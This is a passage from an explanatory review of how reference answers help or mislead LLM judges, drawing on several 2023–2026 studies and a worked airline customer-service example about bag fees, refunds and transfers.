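The second and fifth columns of figures in the kappa table show how much a judge gains from seeing its own answer. For Phi-4, agreement over all the questions rose from 0.27 to 0.47. But it stayed at 0.03 on the questions Phi-4 had got wrong, and hardly changed on those it had got right (0.48 without its answer, 0.47 with it). Overall agreement can rise without rising in either group only if the judge's pass rates on the two groups change. Phi-4 probably began to fail more responses to the questions it had got wrong, where more responses were wrong. It was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

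A judge that grades against its own answer also tends to favour its own mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and smaller when it had the checked solution. If an airline used the same model as assistant and judge, the model might make the same wrong guess about a bag fee in both roles, and the judge would then find that the response matched its reference.

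### When the reference contradicts what the judge believes

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing true reference answers with false ones. They took questions from four public datasets and prepared a true and a false answer to each, both in full sentences. The judge then graded both answers twice, once against the true reference and once against the false one. The correct verdict depended only on whether the answer matched the reference in the prompt, so half of the answers should pass under either reference, and chance accuracy is 50%.

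In the random version, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the dataset. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In the plausible version, GPT-5 wrote a believable error, for example that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

The test covered thirteen judges. The losses were largest with random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the results for six of the judges on that set.

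| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with the false reference | Answers matching the false reference that it passed | True answers contradicting the false reference that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
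| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o behaved as though an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. It failed even most of the true answers, which it would have passed if it had simply replaced the reference with its own knowledge. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B made the opposite error and passed most answers that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge.

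The judge's own knowledge appears to cause the loss. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement reference was an answer the judge itself had given, so the judge could follow the procedure when the reference didn't conflict with its knowledge. The loss was also smaller on questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because judges have weaker beliefs about them.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table gives the average accuracy loss across the four datasets, calculated from the published results.

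| Prompt | Loss with random replacements | Loss with plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 points | 14 points |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 24 points | 12 points |
| Given examples with replaced references | 34 points | 16 points |
| Told to reason before answering | 39 points | 8 points |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote | 41 points | 6 points |

None of these changes removed the problem. Telling the judge to rely on the reference was the only one that clearly reduced the loss with random replacements. Reasoning reduced the loss with plausible replacements but increased it with random ones on three of the four datasets. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect and that the real answer was Shere Khan, then marked an answer that matched the reference exactly as incorrect.

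GPT-5, a newer judge, did far better than GPT-4o did with any of these prompts, losing at most 2.8 points on any dataset. This casts some doubt on Lee and colleagues' conclusion that greater capability does not solve the problem, which they base mainly on comparisons between larger and smaller models of the same family. They also tested the prompts only on GPT-4o, so a developer with a current judge should first measure whether that judge has the problem.

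Judges seldom do this with ordinary references. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), people checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts against the reference and found one error. The judge had used its own knowledge to pass an answer that fitted another reading of an ambiguous question.

### Judges that follow a wrong reference

Other experiments found that judges relied too heavily on a false reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), some judges received a deliberately wrong solution to a physics problem. They sometimes gave almost no marks to a student whose correct answer differed from it. Gemini's ranking of the students had a correlation of 0.845 with the human ranking when it received no solution, and 0.744 when it received the false one.

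Krumdick and colleagues found the same with subtly wrong reference solutions to financial and mathematical questions. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question did no harm (0.50). Most of the errors caused by the subtly wrong references were correct answers marked as wrong.

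These results are compatible with the Mowgli case. A judge can see at once that Bing Russell is not in *The Jungle Book*, but it would have to redo a long calculation to find the mistake in a worked solution. The studies also score judges differently, since a judge that follows a false reference is counted as wrong in the physics and finance tests but as right in the test with replaced answers.

Both kinds of failure matter to an operator. The airline sets its own fees, so the judge should accept a surprising figure if it is current. But if the airline raises the fee and forgets to update the reference, a judge that follows the reference will fail every response that quotes the new fee.

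### Prices, deadlines and mandatory disclaimers

Some operator-intent questions closely resemble these tests. The airline might want its assistant to quote a $35 fee for the first checked bag, state a 48-hour limit for free cancellation, or include a disclaimer that fares can change until the customer pays. The company can write down the right content in advance, and a judge can compare a reply with it.

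A judge is unlikely to have learned a conflicting figure for this airline's bag fee, so it will probably follow the reference. It is more likely to misgrade replies about the cancellation limit. If it has learned that airlines usually allow 24 hours, it may fail a reply that correctly says 48, or pass one that says 24. As with unusual definitions of "unsafe", the developer can test the judge on replies that should get different grades under the airline's rule and the usual one.

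Even a single right answer can have exceptions that the reference omits. If the airline waives the bag fee for members of its loyalty programme, a judge whose reference contains only "$35" may fail a reply that correctly tells a member the bag is free. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with reference answers graded 624 responses and made 66 errors by being too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete, and 5 by being too lenient. On 26 answers that the references wrongly counted as incorrect, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. The airline should therefore supply the full fee table when the price depends on the customer.

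*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance on legal questions with official answers. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of responses, wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%. A developer with a judge like this could find almost all of its mistakes by having people review only the responses it failed, which were 37.9% of the total.

Many of those false fails were accurate answers that were less specific than the official one. Some human graders reject such answers too. The grading guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) count "December" as wrong when the reference is "December 20", though they allow extra true details. The airline would have to say whether "bags cost between $30 and $50" is good enough, because the reference alone doesn't settle it.

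Checking for a mandatory disclaimer requires less interpretation. If the wording is fixed, a program can search for it. If paraphrases are acceptable, the judge can compare the reply's meaning with a reference. That reference should contain only the disclaimer, not a full sample reply, because the rest of a good reply can vary. As with a checklist, a reply can pass this check and still promise an unapproved refund, because the check covers only the disclaimer.

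## Reference answers when several responses are acceptable

The airline would accept several replies to the bereaved traveller. If the developer gives the judge one of them as the reference, the judge may mark the others down for differing from it.

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) showed early on, in *JudgeLM*, how much a reference answer can affect a judge's decisions. They had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to about 105,000 questions, with and without a reference, and most pairs got different scores under the two conditions. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes. They then trained smaller open models on GPT-4's judgements and showed in an example that a new reference could change which answer the trained judge preferred, with no further training.

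Zhu and colleagues present this as a convenience, because a developer can set a judge's preferences by choosing its reference. But the reference doesn't show which of its features the developer cares about. An airline might supply the guidance response only to show the right tone, and the judge might mark down replies that lack flight advice or a link to the refund form.

### A correct summary that misled the judge

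Kumar and colleagues measured this kind of harm on FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. The reference was FRANK's human-written summary of each article. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 310 of the machine-written summaries, which contained 320 false sentences and 312 correct ones.

| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged | False sentences caught |
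|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.565 | 80% | 93% |
| Summary and article | 0.769 | 31% | 84% |
| Summary and reference | 0.552 | 85% | about 95% |
| Summary, article and reference | 0.618 | 70% | 93% |

Without the article, the judge flagged nearly everything. Seeing the article made it much more selective and raised its balanced accuracy, but showing it the reference answer as well removed about three-quarters of that gain. Showing the reference answer alone was no better than showing neither.

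The judge caught more false sentences when it had the reference as well as the article, but apparently only because it flagged more sentences of every kind. With the article alone, it left 69% of the correct sentences and about 16% of the false ones unflagged. With the reference added, it flagged a net 57% of the previously unflagged correct sentences and 56% of the previously unflagged false ones. The extra flags were therefore no more likely to mark a false sentence than flags placed at random among the unflagged sentences.

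Kumar and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that every summary leaves something out. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed an airport, that airlines cancelled 40 flights and that the airport reopened that evening. The judge could then go wrong as follows:

1. The human-written summary mentions the closure and the cancellations.
2. The machine-written summary mentions the closure and the reopening, and both statements are true.
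3. The judge looks for the reopening in the human-written summary and doesn't find it.
4. The article would confirm the reopening, but comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article. The judge relies on the reference and reports an unsupported claim.

The experiment measured how often the judge flagged sentences, not how it reached its decisions. The judge's false-fail rate with both texts (70%) was closer to its rate with the reference alone (85%) than with the article alone (31%), which fits this account. But Kumar and colleagues describe the last step as their interpretation. A direct test would check whether most of the correct sentences the judge flagged contained information that the reference had left out.

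Two repeats with new verdicts gave nearly the same balanced accuracies for the reference alone (0.555 and 0.551) and for the reference with the article (0.619 and 0.627). The result still comes from one collection of summaries and one judge. The flagging rates are higher than a single run would give, because the team counted a complaint if the judge made it in any of three runs.

### Better choices between two responses

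Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that references helped the judges. They used 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had marked the better response. GPT-4o wrote the references, and eleven open models judged each pair in both orders. The table gives the judges' average accuracy with seven prompts, including two from earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF.

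| Prompt | Reference shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar prompt | No | 72.3% |
| HREF prompt | No | 72.5% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | No | 73.7% |
| LLMBar prompt | Yes | 74.0% |
| HREF prompt | Yes | 74.8% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% |

The team wrote its own prompts for using a reference, RefEval and RefMatch. In RefEval, they describe the reference as correct and effective, and ask the judge to check facts against it and compare how closely each response matches it. In RefMatch, they only ask which response is more similar to the reference.

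RefEval scores 6.8 points higher than the LLMBar prompt, but part of that gain comes from better general instructions. It scores 5.4 points higher than the team's own prompt without a reference. Adding a reference to the two older prompts, with little guidance on how to use it, improved each by only about 2 points.

Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% with the team's reference-free prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o scored 86.8% without a reference and 87.6% with RefEval and references it had written itself. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from giving a weak judge a stronger model's knowledge. GPT-4o and the 11 judges are now old models, and a current judge may gain little from a reference it could have written itself.

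Stronger judges were slightly more accurate when a person had improved the references. One of the researchers edited 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the responses the judge would compare. On the 319 pairs in that dataset, RefEval's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% with GPT-4o as the judge and from 86.7% to 88.6% with GPT-4.1. The team had chosen those 23 cases because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so the new references could do little to lower accuracy.

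Shi and colleagues also had judges rate one response at a time from 1 to 5, and counted a judge as accurate if it gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. References raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% on average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This measure would not show whether a reference made the judge stricter with both responses.

### Why a reference helps in one test and harms in the other

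The two tests measure different things. On FRANK, a sentence is correct if the article supports it, whether or not it resembles the reference. In Shi and colleagues' datasets, the label is a human preference, and similarity to a strong model's answer predicts that preference fairly well. RefMatch, which has the judge consider little besides that similarity, reached 77.7%.

This difference matters more than the fact that FRANK contains summaries. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets also consists of summaries, and RefEval raised accuracy on it from 71.0% to 74.5%.

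Asking a judge to choose between two responses can also hide some anchoring on the reference. If neither response resembles the reference, the judge may mark both down and still pick the better one. On FRANK, by contrast, each wrongly flagged sentence counts as an error. A reference can still make choices between two responses less accurate. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose between responses to general instructions from AlpacaFarm, and its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 67.7% when it had its own answer as a reference.

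In one of their examples, a user asks which word group "Happy, Joyful" belongs to. One response assigns only "Happy" to emotions, and the other says "Emotions", which covers both words. GPT-4's own answer, reasonable under a different reading of the question, was that the words are synonyms. With this answer as the reference, the judge criticized both responses for not calling the words synonyms and chose the worse one.

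Reference quality doesn't seem to explain why the two tests disagree. Kumar and colleagues describe the FRANK references as correct, yet they did harm. Shi and colleagues tried references from much weaker models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.4% with references from the small model Tulu 2 7B, 83.2% with no references and 85.6% with GPT-4o's.

The instructions probably matter more. RefEval beat plain insertion by at least 4 points, but its prompt also includes an instruction to discourage content "that goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". That rule suits a dataset in which people prefer short, exact answers. On FRANK, a judge following it would mark down the true sentence about the airport reopening. Shi and colleagues did not report a test of RefEval without the rule, so we don't know how much the rule contributed to the gain.

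The remaining explanation is how much good responses vary, and Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for it. For six tasks, they measured how similar the responses were to the reference, and divided the judge's performance with the reference by its performance without one. A ratio below 1 means the judge performed worse with the reference.

| Task | Similarity of responses to the reference | Performance ratio |
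|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 1.20 |
| Describing data in words | 59 | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench questions | 25 | 1.00 |
| Summaries | 24 | 1.02 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 13 | 0.95 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.74 |

The reference helped most with translation, where good responses resemble one another, and hurt most with story endings, where they can differ completely. The four tasks in between show little pattern. The reference didn't hurt on summaries here, perhaps because the judge was rating their quality rather than looking for false sentences.

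*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 kinds of task within one study. Judges chose between two responses, with or without a human-written reference, and the researchers compared each choice with those of four people who had not seen the reference. The table shows the judges' agreement with people on six of the 11 kinds.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, no reference | Llama 3.1 70B, reference | GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | GPT-4 Turbo, reference |
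|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | 64.8% | 73.0% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| Free writing, such as poems | 64.1% | 70.3% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Summaries | 68.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% |

The reference answer raised both judges' agreement with people on closed questions and extraction, where the user's text usually contains the answer. On brainstorming, it lowered Llama's agreement and didn't change GPT-4 Turbo's. Results on the other open-ended tasks were mixed, and Llama improved on free writing even though that task is open-ended too. Each task had about 160 pairs on average, so a change of 3 points amounts to about five pairs.

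Shi and colleagues left HREF's open questions, brainstorming and summaries out of their tests, partly because they considered some of these tasks too subjective. They also kept only pairs of summaries on which all annotators agreed. Their result therefore covers mostly cases in which one response is clearly better, and provides little evidence about a pair like the guidance and transfer responses, both of which the airline would accept.

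### How one reference can hide good behaviour

Suppose the airline's developer uses the guidance response as the reference, and the judge fails most transfers to a human agent because they contain no flight advice and no link to the web form. This error matters most when two versions of the assistant differ in how often they transfer customers. The table uses invented numbers for 100 replies from each version, and its last two columns show the share of each kind of reply that the judge passes.

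| Kind of reply | Version A | Version B | Passed without a reference | Passed with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 80 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Transfer | 0 | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| Promise of a refund | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10% |

The airline would accept 80 of version A's replies and 90 of version B's. Without a reference, the judge passes 82 replies from each version and so misses the improvement. With the reference, it passes 74 from version A but only 54 from version B, because it penalises version B's transfers. The developer would then keep version A, the worse assistant, which makes twice as many unauthorised promises.

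In this example, the reference also raises the judge's balanced accuracy over all 200 replies from 0.69 to 0.82, because it helps the judge reject refund promises and most of the acceptable replies are guidance. The developer would notice the problem only by checking the pass rate separately for each kind of acceptable reply.

Comparing responses in pairs might not help either. Like the reference, the refund response links to the web form, but the transfer response does not. A judge that picks the response closer to the reference could therefore prefer the refund response, even though it makes an unauthorised promise.

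### Leaving the reference out or adding more

The simplest remedy is to give the judge the source material without a reference. On FRANK, the article alone gave the best result. For the airline, the closest equivalent is the system prompt, though it doesn't determine whether a transfer is acceptable the way an article determines whether a sentence is true.

A developer can also decide for each kind of task whether to give the judge a reference answer. Lyu and colleagues did this for HREF, and *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the procedure. The judge gets human-written references for seven of the 11 kinds of task but not for brainstorming or summaries, and a similarity measure replaces the judge for the other two. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this combination agreed with people 69.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the judge had references for every task. The gain is probably somewhat overstated,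 because they chose the best method for each task on the same data they used to measure agreement.

If the developer uses references, several should represent the acceptable replies better than one. This idea predates language-model judges. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) added human-written replies to a set of everyday conversations. Most automatic metrics scored human replies below those of dialogue systems when they compared responses with a single reference. With several references, the metrics consistently ranked the human replies higher. But more references also raised the scores of dull replies, because each reference is another text for a reply to resemble.

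The extra references need to differ in what they do. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used language models to reword one reference in several ways, and found that automatic scores, including those from language-model judges, agreed better with human ratings. This method accounts for differences in wording, but ten rewordings of the guidance response would still not include a transfer.

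How the judge combines the references also matters. Shi and colleagues had judges compare each pair of responses several times, with a different model's reference each time, and took a majority vote. This raised average accuracy on four datasets only from 78.2% to 78.9%. When they put three references into one prompt instead, accuracy was 76.2% if the judge considered overall similarity to all three and 74.8% if it looked for the best match to any one. These prompts differed from RefEval in other ways, so the number of references may not explain the lower scores.

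Majority voting could be a poor rule for the airline. If two references give guidance and one shows a transfer, the transfer response may lose two to one. A reply should pass if it is acceptable in the same way as at least one reference. But that rule could let the refund response through, since most of it resembles the guidance response. The judge would still need a separate check against promising money.

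### References adapted to the response

*RevisEval* has a model improve the response being graded and uses the revision as the reference, so no reference is chosen in advance. The judge then grades the original response against the revision. The revision usually keeps the original's general approach, so differences between the two should reflect faults in the response rather than a different choice of content. When the judge compares two responses, the model revises one of them, chosen at random, and can use the other as guidance.

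Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 as both reviser and judge. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the judge's ratings matched human ratings on four writing tasks.

| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Describing data in words | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
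| Story endings | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

The human-written reference had made the judge worse at grading story endings, but with the adapted one it did slightly better than with no reference. On AlpacaFarm, accuracy was 70.9% with no reference, 67.7% with GPT-4's own answers as references, and 72.9% with adapted references. The extra model call doesn't explain the improvement, because three rounds of judging without a reference reached only 71.9%.

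The weakness of this method for an operator is that the reviser may keep what makes a response unacceptable. If it reads the refund response without knowing that the airline hasn't authorised such promises, it may improve the condolences and leave the promise in. The judge would then find that the original closely matches its reference and pass it. The reviser needs the system prompt too, and has to infer from it that the promise should be removed. If it can do that reliably, the judge may be able to do so without a revision. Zhang and colleagues' tasks come from general collections, so they don't test this.

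### Presenting the reference as one example

A simpler remedy is to tell the judge that the reference is only one example. Prompts for grading exams do this. A prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes the reference proof as "not necessarily the only valid solution". *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, makes the reference the standard but has the judge award comparable points for defensible, soundly reasoned alternatives. These prompts show that developers expect judges to anchor on the reference, but not how much the wording reduces this effect.

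A similar instruction did not stop judges from following the false solutions in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Their average error was 0.316 of the available marks with a false solution, compared with 0.127 with none. Correct solutions made little difference on answers that deserved full marks, where the average error was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with a correct one. But most of these questions were worth only one or two marks and had a single right answer, so judges had little opportunity to anchor on a correct solution. Repeating the FRANK experiment with and without such an instruction would be a better test and would be inexpensive.

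A scored example from another prompt can show the judge how strictly to grade without suggesting what the reply should contain. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate four responses to each of 1,753 prompts and counted how often the best one received the highest rating. Adding one such example raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%. Examples from a different category of task worked as well as those from the same category, which suggests that the judge learned mainly about the rating scale rather than the content. The benefit disappeared when they averaged eight ratings for each response.

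Scored examples had a larger effect on strictness in the physics study, when the judges marked sets of short essays. Showing the judges five sets at different levels, each with its human marks, raised their average mark from 53.6 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3. The examples didn't help the judges rank the essays as people did, but the human markers hardly agreed on the ranking themselves. An airline whose judge fails too many replies could use scored examples to make it more lenient, but the examples won't necessarily help the judge recognise good replies.

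### Turning a reference into requirements

A developer can also extract requirements from the reference and give the judge only those. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, uses a model to turn each official solution into a grading scheme with points for separate steps. The model is prompted to treat the official solution as authoritative and to allow an alternative only if it appears in that solution. This keeps the model from inventing requirements, but a valid approach missing from the official solution may earn no points.

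The same procedure, applied to the guidance response, might produce four requirements: offer condolences, explain how to book the earliest flight, explain how to change to it, and link to the refund form. The transfer response would then fail for the same reason as before, because the checklist would still anchor the judge to the guidance response and require too much. Someone at the airline would have to mark the flight advice and the link as optional.

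A model that lists what the reference contains will probably also omit the most important requirement, which is not to promise money. The guidance response meets it, but nothing in the text shows that this was deliberate. The developer could make the limit clear by also showing the judge the refund response, labelled as unacceptable and with the reason. Lail and Markham provide weak evidence that such examples help. A scored example of a bad response gave an accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 72.4% for a good one, but the difference is small and their examples came from other prompts. For the bereaved traveller, the developer could show the judge all three replies, marking the guidance and transfer responses as acceptable and the refund response as unacceptable. None of these studies tested that combination.
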